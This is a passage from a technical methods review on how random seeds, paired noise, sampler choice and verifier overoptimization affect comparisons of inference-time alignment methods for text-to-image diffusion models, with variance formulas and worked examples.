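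*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) covers 1,024 seeds and about 46 million images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, a one-step model. A classifier given only the finished image identified its seed with over 99.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 0.1%. Some seeds tended to produce grey images or borders regardless of the prompt. The classifier's accuracy does not show that some seeds are better, but their FID scores do. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the FID of each seed over 10,000 prompts ranged from 21.60 to 31.97 (lower is better), and the ranking largely held on another 10,000 prompts.

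These models are now old, and later tests are less encouraging. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) compared random seeds with "golden" seeds, which had done well on other prompts. The table shows average ImageReward scores, with three images per prompt.

| Model | DrawBench, random | DrawBench, golden | Pick-a-Pic, random | Pick-a-Pic, golden |
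|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

Golden seeds helped a lot only on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a close relative of the model in the 2024 study. They did not help on Hunyuan-DiT. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, they raised ImageReward on DrawBench by 0.09 but lowered PickScore, another preference model's score, from 22.22 to 22.02. Good seeds therefore seem to exist for the Stable Diffusion 2 models, but the evidence for newer models is weak.

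Noise tailored to each prompt might still help newer models. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) reports a win rate of about 75% for such a method on FLUX with Pick-a-Pic prompts. However, its ordinary FLUX images average −1.94 on ImageReward, far below what other studies find for older models, so the baseline may have been unusually weak.

### Why an average moves much less

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPrompter*, tested a prompt-rewriting method on 1,060 prompts, repeating the test with five seeds. The standard deviation of the scores between seeds was only 0.12 to 0.56 points. They say that lucky and unlucky images cancel out over so many prompts, and that the seed affects layout more than content.

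This is compatible with the large differences between seeds in the 2024 studies. Suppose the score for prompt $c$ and starting noise $\omega$ is

$$Y_{c,\omega}=m_c+a_\omega+r_{c,\omega},$$

where $m_c$ is the prompt's average score, $a_\omega$ is how much better this noise does on all the prompts, and $r_{c,\omega}$ is luck specific to the pair. Let $a$ and $r$ have variances $\tau^2$ and $\nu^2$. If each of $n$ prompts has its own noise, the average score has variance

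$$\frac{\tau^2+\nu^2}{n},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If all prompts start from the same noise, the variance is

$$\tau^2+\frac{\nu^2}{n},$$

and no number of prompts can bring it below $\tau^2$.

The 2024 studies used the same noise for every prompt to measure $\tau$. Based on the five scores in Li and colleagues' test, $\tau$ was about 4.6 points for prompts with four objects. If each of their 480 images had started from its own noise, two runs would have differed only by the 2.1 points expected from chance. FID behaves similarly, although it is not an average of image scores. It varied by almost half between the best and worst seeds when 10,000 images shared one noise, but had a standard deviation of 0.4% when Dufour and colleagues drew new noise for each of 50,000 ImageNet images.

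The mix of prompts also affects $\tau$. A layout with room for four objects helps on every prompt that asks for four objects, but not on a portrait or a landscape. $\tau$ is therefore probably small over a varied prompt set, even when all prompts share a noise. Resetting the generator to the same seed before each prompt is riskier on a set that tests only counting than on a broad one. Giving each prompt its own noise avoids the problem without extra compute.

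Repeated runs on newer models also mostly show small deviations. *WISE* (2025) tests whether generators can apply knowledge of the world, *PROPS* (2026) tests whether they keep track of how an object currently looks, and *TextCanvasBench* (2026) tests whether they can render long texts. The table gives scores in points out of 100.

| Test | Model | Runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
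| World knowledge | FLUX.1-dev | 5 | 42.3 | 0.5 |
| World knowledge | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 5 | 40.4 | 0.9 |
| World knowledge | FLUX.1-schnell | 5 | 33.9 | 2.3 |
| Current look of an object | FLUX.3-klein | 3 | 30.0 | 1.4 |
| Current look of an object | Qwen-Image-2.1 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Long texts (200 prompts) | Qwen-Image | 3 | 79.2 | 1.1 |

Deviations this small don't change most rankings of models. On *WISE*, the top four of eleven models kept their places with all five seeds, and only adjacent models with similar scores changed places further down. But the scores of competing alignment methods on one generator are usually about that close, so a deviation of one point can easily reverse their order.

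The evaluator also affects how stable a ranking is. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) ranked four models on 1,000 image captions with three seeds. VQAScore gave the same order each time, but one pair of models swapped places between seeds under CLIPScore, and one pair did under DSGScore, which uses a separate question to check each part of the prompt. Zhang and Wan conclude that these two metrics are less trustworthy, although the swapped models were nearly tied and three seeds are few. They also found that raising every pixel value by one, an invisible change, shifted an image's DSGScore by 3.1 points on average. Some of the apparent variation between seeds may therefore be evaluator noise.

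### How much variation to expect

For a success rate, such as the share of correct images on GenEval, theory gives an upper limit. Suppose a method returns one image for each of $n$ fixed prompts, each from its own noise, and the image for prompt $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$. A single outcome has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The variances of independent outcomes add up, so the standard deviation of the success rate from run to run is

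$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)-s_p^2}{n}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$ and $s_p^2$ is their variance. With GenEval's 553 prompts and 57% success, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times0.43}{553}}\approx0.021 .$$

The actual deviation is lower because some prompts almost always succeed and others almost always fail, which makes $s_p^2$ large. Using SDXL's scores on GenEval's six tasks as the $p_i$ gives a deviation of 0.016, and differences in difficulty within each task would lower it further. Generating $m$ images per prompt divides the deviation by $\sqrt m$.

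The formula can also help interpret the deviation of 0.0033 that *Images Talk Back* (2026) reports for GenEval with six seeds per prompt. If this figure described runs with one image per prompt, almost every prompt would have to either always succeed or always fail. Averaging six images per prompt lowers the upper limit on the deviation from 0.021 to 0.009, so the figure more likely describes the average over all six seeds. Papers should say which deviation they report, because the two would differ here by a factor of about 2.4.

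The standard deviation also helps to spot differences that the seed cannot explain. In Wu and colleagues' repeated runs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 60.9 with the original prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.43. In their main results, the same baseline scored 67.5, about 15 standard deviations higher, so either a setting changed or one of the numbers must be wrong. The rewriting method scored almost the same in both places, so its gain over the baseline is 8.9 points in the repeated runs but only 2.0 in the main results.

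A single seed can be enough to rank two methods on one metric but not on another. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correcting Guided Diffusion Trajectories with Spectral Alignment*, compared their guidance method with ordinary guidance on SDXL, using ten seeds and 1,000 prompts per seed. On HPSv2, their method led by 0.0050, more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds, so any one of the ten seeds would probably have given the same ranking. On FID, it led by 0.63, but the standard deviations between seeds were 0.56 and 0.50 for the two methods. If the two methods' runs were independent, about one in five single-seed comparisons would have ranked them in the wrong order.

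### Reporting the best run

Reporting only the highest of several runs inflates a score, just as choosing the best of several settings on the test prompts does. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, by the $e_N$ formula for best-of-N. With a standard deviation of 0.021, this adds 0.032 to the GenEval score, twice PSP's lead over best-of-4 on SDXL.

The table gives the upper limits for other prompt sets, assuming one image per prompt and 57% success.

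| Prompts | Standard deviation of one run | Added by reporting the best of 3 | Added by reporting the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.2 points | 7.6 points |
| 553 | 2.1 points | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,600 | 1.2 points | 1.0 point | 1.9 points |

Choosing the seed with the largest lead over the baseline biases the result even more. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.021 and their runs are independent, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.030, and the best of ten leads will be about 0.046 too high on average. A researcher can introduce the same bias unintentionally by checking for bugs and rerunning after a disappointing score but accepting a pleasing one straight away. Reporting the average of all ten runs removes this bias and cuts the standard deviation of the score from 0.021 to 0.007, with no further computation.

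### When choosing a seed is a legitimate method

Best-of-N also chooses among seeds, but it uses a verifier to choose separately for each prompt, before anyone evaluates the result. A user with a new prompt can do the same and expect the same benefit. This requires $N$ images and $N$ verifier calls, which should count toward the compute budget. A user can't expect that benefit from a seed chosen because it scored well on the test prompts, since much of its advantage was luck on those prompts.

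Golden seeds can be a legitimate method if researchers find them on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Li and colleagues did. They tried 100 seeds, generating 60 images per seed for each number of objects from two to six, for a total of 30,000 images. The separate test was essential because, with a success rate of about 30%, the best of 100 equally good seeds would appear about 15 points better than average on 60 images by chance. On new object categories and backgrounds, the three best seeds for each number raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 43.0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 34.3% to 40.3% on PixArt-α. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, nearly all of the gain came from prompts with three or four objects. Users lose variety with this method, because only a few starting noises remain for each kind of prompt.

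Zhang and colleagues' method, ABSS, chooses seeds while sampling. It starts many seeds, runs a few denoising steps and continues only those with the strongest attention to the prompt's main nouns. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it raised ImageReward on DrawBench from 0.01 to 0.28. But it used 73 NFE per image, compared with 50 for the random baseline. Three ABSS images take 219 NFE, enough for four ordinary images, so a fairer baseline would generate four and use a verifier to discard one.

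### Testing on a single checkpoint

Running more sampling seeds on one network reduces the uncertainty from sampling, but not the uncertainty from training the generator. Dufour and colleagues measured both effects on their 25 ImageNet networks, which differ only in their training seed, by computing FID for each with ten sampling seeds. The average FID was 34.74. Resampling from one network gave a standard deviation of 0.14 (0.4%), while the averages of the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.44 (1.3%).

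When only the noise added to the training images varied, the deviation between networks was 0.34. It was 0.29 when only the initial weights varied and 0.22 when only the order of the data varied. With larger models and longer training, the deviation still stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average FID. With the largest model, the luckiest of about 20 networks needed half as many training steps as the unluckiest to reach the same FID, so a paper that compared only those two could have reported a twofold speedup that was due entirely to the seed.

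Most inference-time alignment papers test each generator at a single checkpoint, meaning one saved set of trained weights. The 1.3% figure does not directly apply to a comparison between two methods on that checkpoint, because both use the same weights. But the gap between the methods could change with different weights, since a method may suit one network better than another. Tuning the guidance strength reordered the 25 networks, which gives some reason to expect this.

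A win on one checkpoint of FLUX.1-dev is useful to the many people who use those weights, but it is weaker evidence that the method would win on a retrained FLUX or on flow models in general. Few teams can retrain a large generator, so testing on several public ones is the practical substitute. Researchers should avoid comparing one team's method on its own network with another team's method on a different network. Dufour and colleagues advise treating FID gaps below about 2% as inconclusive in such comparisons. Their figures come from one model family on ImageNet, and prompt fidelity in text-to-image models may vary more or less.

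### Seeds that nobody published

Without the original seeds, other researchers cannot reproduce a score exactly. In *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared their method with Autoguidance, which steers a generator away from the predictions of a weaker version of itself. The Autoguidance paper did not disclose its seeds, and when they ran Autoguidance themselves, they got a slightly worse score than the published one on FD-DINOv2, a metric similar to FID that uses a different network to compare images. They could not tell how much of the gap came from the seeds and how much from differences in setup.

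The researchers ran both methods themselves with the same seeds, because comparing their new score with the published one would have mixed this unexplained gap with the effect of the method. They then repeated the comparison with several other seeds. Their method scored higher each time, which supports the ranking even though they have not reproduced the published score.

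## Giving every method the same random numbers

Shenoy and colleagues ran both their methods on the same seeds, so neither could score better because of luckier noise. In computer simulation, this technique is called common random numbers. An engineer comparing two factory layouts, for example, would have the same orders arrive at the same times in both, so that a busy day cannot make one layout look worse. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which covers factory and call-centre models, describes it as probably the most widely used way to reduce variance in such comparisons. It suits image generators well because all their randomness comes from noise that a program can reproduce.

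### How much pairing saves

Let $A$ and $B$ be the scores of two methods for one prompt, and let $a$ and $b$ be their deviations from their own averages. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

If each method draws its own noise, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If the methods share the noise, a draw that gives one method a good image will often give the other a good image too. The covariance is then positive, which reduces the variance of the difference. The expected difference is the same either way, so sharing noise affects only the precision.

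If both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.6, this is $0.8\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for unpaired scores, so a paired comparison with 400 images per method is as precise as an unpaired one with 1,000. Pairing reduces the number of images needed by a factor of 10 at a correlation of 0.9, but only by a factor of 1.4 at 0.3. It makes no difference at zero, and at −0.3 it requires 30% more images.

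The difference between two methods' GenEval scores has a standard deviation of up to 0.030 when the runs are independent. A correlation of 0.6 between the two methods' scores lowers this to 0.019. That is still larger than PSP's lead of 0.016 over best-of-4 on SDXL, so even a paired experiment needs several runs to confirm a lead of this size.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect of pairing seeds in a simulated economy where a learning algorithm sets taxes. The simulation was run with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between outcomes with the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and on the algorithm's goal. In one setting, the basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by −0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating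 the 44 runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which would have left the result inconclusive. Image generators may have quite different correlations.

An experimenter who has kept both methods' scores for every seed can find out how much common random numbers helped by comparing $\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)$ with $\mathrm{Var}(A-B)$. This avoids repeating the runs without common random numbers, which is the only way to find out according to the 2013 simulation study. The comparison has to be made within each prompt. Across prompts, two methods' scores correlate even with separate noise, because easy prompts are easy for both. One check is to subtract method B's score on a prompt's second noise from method A's score on its first. If these differences vary no more than the differences with matched noises, sharing the noise did not help.

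### Why one seed at the start is not enough

Many programs set a seed once, at the start of the experiment, and then draw every random number from the same stream. Two methods with the same seed then start the first prompt with the same noise, but they usually start the second with unrelated noise, because they have drawn different amounts of random numbers by then. For example, best-of-4 with a deterministic sampler draws four noise arrays for the first prompt, while Feynman-Kac steering with four particles and 100 noisy steps draws about 400, plus the random numbers for resampling.

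The mistake is easy to miss because both configuration files list the same seed. It does not bias the comparison, but it removes the extra precision gained from pairing. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung et al., 2026) lists other ways to lose the pairing even when both methods draw equally many random numbers. Restarting a failed job, dividing the prompts among GPUs differently, changing the batch size or drawing a few random numbers for a diagnostic can all change the noise for every later image.

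Resetting the generator to the same seed before each prompt would restore the pairing, but every prompt would then start from the same noise, so an unusually good or bad draw would affect all of them.

### A separate seed for each prompt

Esmati and colleagues instead compute a seed for each prompt from the run's seed $s$ and the prompt's number $i$:

$$s_i=1{,}000{,}003\,s+i .$$

A new random number generator, seeded with $s_i$, then draws the noise for that image only. For example, prompt 17 of run 2 always gets seed 2,000,023, regardless of which GPU processes it or what was generated before it. All methods and guidance strengths therefore start from the same noise for a given prompt and run.

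The large multiplier gives each run its own block of seeds, which cannot overlap with the next run's because Esmati and colleagues use only 5,000 prompts. With the simpler rule $s+i$, prompt 1 of run 0 would have the same seed as prompt 0 of run 1. Five runs would then use only 5,004 different noise samples instead of 25,000, so they would not be fully independent.

Their sampler is deterministic, so one noise array per image is all it needs. For methods that need more, the rule can be extended. With up to 32 starting noises per prompt, numbered $j=0$ to 31, the seed could be

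$$s_{i,j}=1{,}000{,}003\,s+32\,i+j .$$

For 5,000 prompts, this uses 160,000 seeds per run, well within the gap between blocks. The noise added during sampling and the random choices in resampling should come from separate generators, so that an extra resampling step does not change the starting noises.

The same seed does not always give the same noise on different models. In Esmati and colleagues' experiments, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 start from identical noise arrays in FP16, a 16-bit number format, while FLUX draws its noise in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. Esmati and colleagues therefore guarantee pairing only within each model. That is enough for comparing methods on one generator, but not for testing whether a particular noise array is lucky across models. The noise also depends on image size, because the array has 16 × 32 × 32 numbers for a 256-pixel image and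 16 times as many for a 1,024-pixel one.

Even when an experiment pairs its seeds well, the added precision can be lost if the results table gives only a separate standard deviation for each method. On Stable Diffusion 3, Esmati and colleagues report an Inception Score, a measure of how recognisable and varied images are, of 32.94 for ordinary guidance and 32.78 for their own method, with standard deviations over five seeds of 0.45 and 0.43. If the runs were independent, the gap of 0.16 would have a standard error of 0.28 and could easily be due to chance. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.09, and ordinary guidance might be slightly better. Readers can't work out the correlation from the two standard deviations, so a paper with paired seeds should also report the standard deviation of the differences.

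### Methods that start from several noises

Some methods use one starting noise per prompt and others use many, so they cannot all have identical inputs. The closest equivalent is for all methods to share an ordered list of starting noises for each prompt. A method that needs eight uses the first eight, best-of-4 uses the first four, and ordinary sampling uses only the first.

Guimarães and Perona prepared a bank of 32 noises per prompt for their deterministic methods (single images, best-of-N and PSP). As in their schedule search, they computed each method's result from saved scores. Repeated runs used non-overlapping groups of noises to keep the runs independent. To measure how often pruning loses the best image, they used nested pools made up of the first 2, 4, 8 or 16 noises in the bank.

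A bank limits the number of independent runs. A bank of 32 noises can be split into four separate groups of eight, but PSP at a compute multiplier of 16 starts from 32, so one run uses the whole bank.

For best-of-N, the effect of nesting can be calculated. Suppose again that the verifier's scores for one prompt are normal with variance 1. Let $M_4$ be the best score among the first four images and $M_8$ the best among all eight. The best scores of the two halves add up to the larger plus the smaller, and each half has the same covariance with $M_8$. It follows that

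$$\mathrm{Cov}(M_4,M_8)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Var}(M_8)+(e_8-e_4)^2\big]=\tfrac12(0.373+0.155)=0.264 .$$

Since $\mathrm{Var}(M_4)=0.492$, the correlation is 0.62. Nesting reduces the variance of the difference from 0.86 to 0.34, a factor of about 2.6. PSP should benefit almost as much when compared with best-of-4, because it usually returns the best of its eight candidates or one nearly as good.

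Sharing noise helps less when one method uses a single start and the other many. The trajectory optimiser of Zhang and colleagues starts from one noise, while its best-of-10 baseline uses ten. Suppose the optimiser improved every image by the same amount, so that its final score depended entirely on its start. Its correlation with best-of-10 would be only 0.17, because the shared noise produces the winner in one case out of ten. Sharing the noise would lower the variance of the difference by about 15%. Running the optimiser from each of the ten noises and averaging the results would reduce the effect of luck on its score much further, at ten times the computation.

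Methods that rewrite prompts can also use shared noise. *FlowCred* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a prompt rewriter together with a video generator. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the noise, it generates 16 videos per request, combining four wordings with the same four seeds. It then compares each wording's score with the average score of the other three on the same seed, and averages the differences over the seeds. If every score has variance $\sigma^2$ and scores with the same seed have correlation $\rho$, the averaged difference has variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/3$, compared with $\sigma^2/3$ if every video had its own seed.

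### Measuring best-of-N from a larger pool

A bank can also give a more precise estimate of best-of-N than any single group of $N$ images. Suppose the bank has $M$ finished images for a prompt, with verifier scores sorted from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(M)}$. Instead of using the first $N$, the experimenter can average over every possible group of $N$. The $i$-th lowest image wins exactly when the group contains it and the other $N-1$ members come from the $i-1$ images below it. The average score of best-of-N is therefore

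$$\hat V_N=\sum_{i=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\,v_{(i)} .$$

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this estimate is unbiased, and rearranges it to avoid very large binomial coefficients. An equivalent shortcut is to give the top image a weight of $N/M$ and find each lower weight from the one above:

$$w_{i-1}=w_i\,\frac{i-N}{i-1}.$$

With eight images and $N=4$ there are 70 possible groups:

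| Rank by verifier score | Groups in which this image wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (highest) | 35 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 20 | 0.286 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |

If a different model evaluates the images, the weights still follow the verifier's ranking but apply to the evaluator's scores:

$$\hat E_N=\sum_{i=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\,e_{[i]},$$

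where $e_{[i]}$ is the evaluator's score for the image that the verifier ranked $i$-th lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which studies language models, uses this form and credits it to Nakano and colleagues. Suppose GenEval accepts the images ranked 7, 6 and 4 in the table but rejects those ranked 8 and 5. Best-of-4 then has an estimated success rate of $(20+10+1)/70=44\%$ on this prompt. A single group of four could only have given 0 or 100%.

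An easy test of the code is to replace each score with $i/(M+1)$. The formula must then return exactly $N/(N+1)$, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) derives for any pool size. For $N=4$ and $M=8$, the result is 0.8.

Ties need some care because many vision-language models give only whole-number scores. Rawal and colleagues found that more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the highest score, and that in roughly 30% of them at least 20 candidates shared it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) counts the groups whose best score is $r$ as

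$$\binom{E}{N}-\binom{L}{N},$$

where $E$ images score at most $r$ and $L$ score less. The tied images then share this weight equally. If the top three of the eight images above were tied, each would get $65/210=0.31$. Without this correction, the estimate would depend on the order in which the program happened to list them.

Random verifier scores cause a different problem. Some language models give the same image different scores when they score it twice, so an image can win partly by luck. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the scores that picked the winner can overstate its expected score. Scoring the winner once more and reporting only the new score removes this bias. The bias does not arise with a verifier such as ImageReward, which always gives the same image the same score.

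Averaging over all groups also makes paired comparisons more precise. The table continues the example of best-of-8 against best-of-4 with normal scores.

| How best-of-4 gets its noises | Variance of the difference | Prompts needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate noises | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| First four of the eight | 0.34 | 389 |
| Average over all 70 groups of four | 0.06 | 71 |

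These savings apply to the verifier's own score on a fixed set of prompts. They are smaller for a separate evaluator whose score correlates only weakly with the verifier's. The experimenter must also finish and evaluate all eight images, which may be too expensive if people do the rating. Only the experiment requires this extra work, since best-of-4 would still generate only four images for a user.

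The formula does not work for resampling methods because their particles affect one another, so four particles taken from a run with eight are not equivalent to a run with four. PSP can be averaged over many groups if the sampler is deterministic and the intermediate scores have been saved, because its result for any group can be computed from those records. A bank of 32 contains about 10.5 million groups of eight, so a random sample of them would be enough.

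### Samplers that add noise

Two methods may use different samplers even when they start from the same noise. Best-of-N works with a deterministic sampler, but resampling methods need added noise, which can change image quality by itself. Researchers may then mistake that change for an effect of the steering.

The effect can be large. Kim, Yoon and colleagues ran several search methods on FLUX with different samplers, using 121 difficult GenAI-Bench prompts and 500 NFE per prompt. The table shows their results for SVDD, one of these methods. VQAScore guided the search, but InstructBLIP, another question-answering model, did not.

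| Method | Sampler | VQAScore | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | deterministic | 0.879 | 0.820 |
| SVDD | deterministic | 0.788 | 0.789 |
| SVDD | with added noise | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| SVDD | with added noise and a diffusion schedule | 0.915 | 0.847 |

In the last row, the sampler also mixes image and noise in the proportions that diffusion models use, which makes the candidates more varied. Changing only the sampler moves SVDD from well below best-of-N to above it. When the sampler adds noise but keeps the ordinary flow schedule, the ranking depends on the evaluator.

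The 2026 studies added noise to their flow models in different ways. Rawal and colleagues used a conversion that in theory leaves the distribution of images unchanged. In the notation used here, a step of size $h$ becomes

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\Big[\hat u+\frac{g_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\Big]+g_t\sqrt h\,z,\qquad \hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\hat u,$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $g_t$ sets its strength. The step removes slightly more of the predicted noise than usual, and the fresh noise makes up for it. The balance is exact only for infinitely small steps and a perfect network, so strong noise can still lower quality. Rawal and colleagues chose $g_t=0.3\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. Halfway through a 50-step run, each step then adds fresh noise equal to about 8% of the current noise level. They used this sampler only for the guided searches and left best-of-N and Flash-BoN deterministic.

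Guimarães and Perona first tried the noisy mode built into the software for Stable Diffusion 3.5. At each step, it replaces all the remaining noise with fresh noise, and it gave consistently worse results. They then wrote their own version, which takes the ordinary step and adds noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma_t\sqrt{(1+\gamma)^2-1}.$$

They tested $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.414 and chose 0.005, which adds about 10% of the current noise level per step, compared with 100% at 0.414. Unlike the conversion above, this version does not remove extra predicted noise to compensate, so the latent is noisier than the network was trained to handle at that step. Some of the harm at high settings may therefore come from this mismatch and not from the randomness itself.

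Their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 come from three samplers. Single images, best-of-4 and PSP used a deterministic sampler. Feynman-Kac steering, breadth-first search, DSearch, SVDD and noise trajectory search used one with the small added noise. Rollover budget forcing used a noisy sampler with a diffusion schedule. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the methods that needed noise used the standard noisy version of DDIM, while best-of-4 and PSP used the deterministic version.

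Each sampler should have its own unsteered control, so that the effect of steering can be separated from the effect of the sampler. In Guimarães and Perona's main comparison, the only single-image scores come from the deterministic sampler. On SDXL that score was 0.529, compared with 0.629 for best-of-4 and 0.627 for Feynman-Kac steering, which used the noisy sampler. If a single unsteered image from the noisy sampler would score 0.510, steering added 0.117, more than the 0.100 that best-of-4 gained. If it would score 0.550, steering added only 0.077.

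This distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know whether steering works or whether a better noisy sampler would help, but a user who wants the best picture can simply compare the final scores. Another control is best-of-4 with the noisy sampler, which chooses among as many images as steering with four particles but scores them only when they are finished.

When a sampler adds noise at each step, the methods being compared can share that noise as well as the starting noise. Best-of-4 and Feynman-Kac steering with four particles can then follow identical paths until the first resampling. The step noise should be assigned to a particle's position in the list, not to the latent that occupies it. If a program copies a latent together with its random generator, both copies will draw the same noise from then on and produce the same image.

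### Where pairing stops helping

The more a method changes the image, the less its result depends on the starting noise. A slight change in guidance usually keeps the layout, so noise that suits one version probably suits the other. Strong steering may replace the layout, and repeated resampling can leave only descendants of one particle. The correlation between the methods' results then falls towards zero, and pairing does less to reduce the number of images needed. Pairing is therefore likely to work best for two similar methods and worst for comparing an aggressive search with an ordinary sample. An experimenter should measure the correlation in a small trial before relying on it to use fewer images.

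Pairing also leaves the variation between prompts untouched. A method may help on counting prompts and do harm on portraits, whatever noise it gets. Let the true difference between two methods vary across prompts with variance $V$, and let each score have variance $\sigma^2$ across noises. With $n$ randomly chosen prompts and $m$ shared noises for each, the average difference has variance

$$\frac1n\Big[V+\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{m}\Big].$$

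Take 553 prompts with one noise each, $\sigma=0.4$ and a standard deviation of 0.15 for the true difference. The standard error is 0.025 without pairing and 0.016 with a correlation of 0.6. Perfect correlation would still leave 0.006, which only more prompts can reduce. (If the claim concerns only these 553 prompts, $V$ drops out.)

Sharing noises between methods can still favor one of them if an experiment reuses the same three noises for every prompt. One of those noises might, for example, lead to a crowded layout that a search can repair but an ordinary sampler cannot. The result would then change with another three noises. Giving each prompt its own noises, shared by all methods, avoids the problem.

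The same risk arises when researchers tune settings on a noise bank and reuse that bank for the test. If they have to use similar prompts for both, they should at least draw new noise samples for the test.

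## Judging images by a score the method did not optimise

A comparison can mislead if the same model, called the verifier, both selects the images and evaluates them, even when the methods have equal running time and use the same prompts and noise. Every verifier makes errors, so a search for the highest score finds both good images and images with inflated scores, and the verifier's own score cannot distinguish them. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, after reward hacking, the same problem in reinforcement learning.

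### How selection picks up errors

Suppose the verifier's score is the sum of real quality and an error:

$$v=q+\eta .$$

The error covers everything that moves the score but does not matter to the user, such as extra points for glossy colours. Let $q$ and $\eta$ vary independently between the images for one prompt, with normal distributions and standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_\eta$. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sigma_v=\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\eta^2}$, and best-of-N raises it by $e_N\sigma_v$ on average. This gain splits in proportion to the two variances:

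$$e_N\sigma_v=e_N\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_v}+e_N\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_v}.$$

The first term is real quality and the second is selected error. With $\sigma_q=0.6$ and $\sigma_\eta=0.8$, the verifier's score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and the gains are:

| $N$ | Gain on the verifier | Gain in quality | Selected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
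| 8 | 1.42 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.75 | 1.32 |

The error in the winning image's score doubles when the number of images to choose from rises from 4 to 32. Scoring the winner again does not remove this error, because a deterministic verifier gives the same image the same score every time.

A separate evaluator, $e=q+\zeta$, has its own error $\zeta$. Its score rises by

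$$e_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2+\mathrm{Cov}(\eta,\zeta)}{\sigma_v}.$$

If the evaluator's errors are unrelated to those of the optimised score, their covariance is zero and the gain in the evaluator's score equals the gain in quality. If both models learned from similar data and overrate the same images, some of the error favoured by selection also raises the evaluator's score. Evaluating with a different model may therefore not provide an independent check.

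In this simple model, selecting from more images always improves quality somewhat, and the verifier's score overstates the gap between best-of-4 and best-of-32 without reversing it. Neither result holds in general. Suppose one image in a hundred has a serious flaw that earns the verifier's top score. Best-of-4 then returns a flawed image for 4% of prompts, best-of-32 for 28% and best-of-100 for 63%, so real quality can fall while the verifier's score keeps rising.

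Rankings can also reverse when a method changes the images during sampling instead of only choosing among finished ones. For example, if a method raises quality by 0.30 and the verifier's error by 1.20, its verifier score rises by 1.50, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4. But best-of-4 improves quality more, by 0.37.

### Testing verifiers against metrics

One way to look for selected error is to run the same method with several verifiers and score every set of images with several metrics. Rawal and colleagues did this for Flash-BoN on the small Wan2.1 model, using ImageReward, VQAScore and HPSv3 (a successor to HPSv2) as metrics. The gains over ordinary sampling were largest when the same model was both verifier and metric: 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. Using general vision-language models as verifiers raised every metric by 6 to 14%.

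The 270% gain in ImageReward looks dramatic mainly because the increase of 0.89, from 0.331 to about 1.22, is divided by a low baseline. The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would not change how the images rank, but it would shrink the gain from 270% to 67%.

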